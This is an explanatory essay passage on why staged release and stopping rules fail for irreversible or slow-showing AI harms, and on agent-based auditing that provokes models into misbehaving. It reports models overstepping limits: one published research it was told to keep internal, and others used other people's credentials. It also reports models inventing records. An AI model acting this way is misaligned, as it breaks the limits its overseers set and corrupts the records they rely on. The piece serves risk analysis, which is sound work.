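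The reply fails altogether for some harms. A stopping rule takes effect only after at least one failure, which is too late if a single failure could kill thousands of people. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for risks that need preparation in advance. Disclosure is often irreversible too. During its internal trial, the long-running model published some research results that it had been told to share only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen the method and begun to use it. The method was for training small language models more efficiently, but if it had been for making a weapon, closing the submission would not have helped much.

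Other harms show up in the developer's counts too late or not at all. If a model makes some people emotionally dependent over several months, a two-week release stage will end before the damage is clear. An attacker who has found a weakness may wait for the full release before using it. If the weights are public, the developer may learn of a serious failure and be unable to stop it, so nearly all protection has to come from work done before release.

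OpenAI uses AI agents to audit models for failures "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment". The agents try to provoke another model into misbehaving, changing the task and the environment after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Such a result proves that a failure is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because the agents search for the worst cases.
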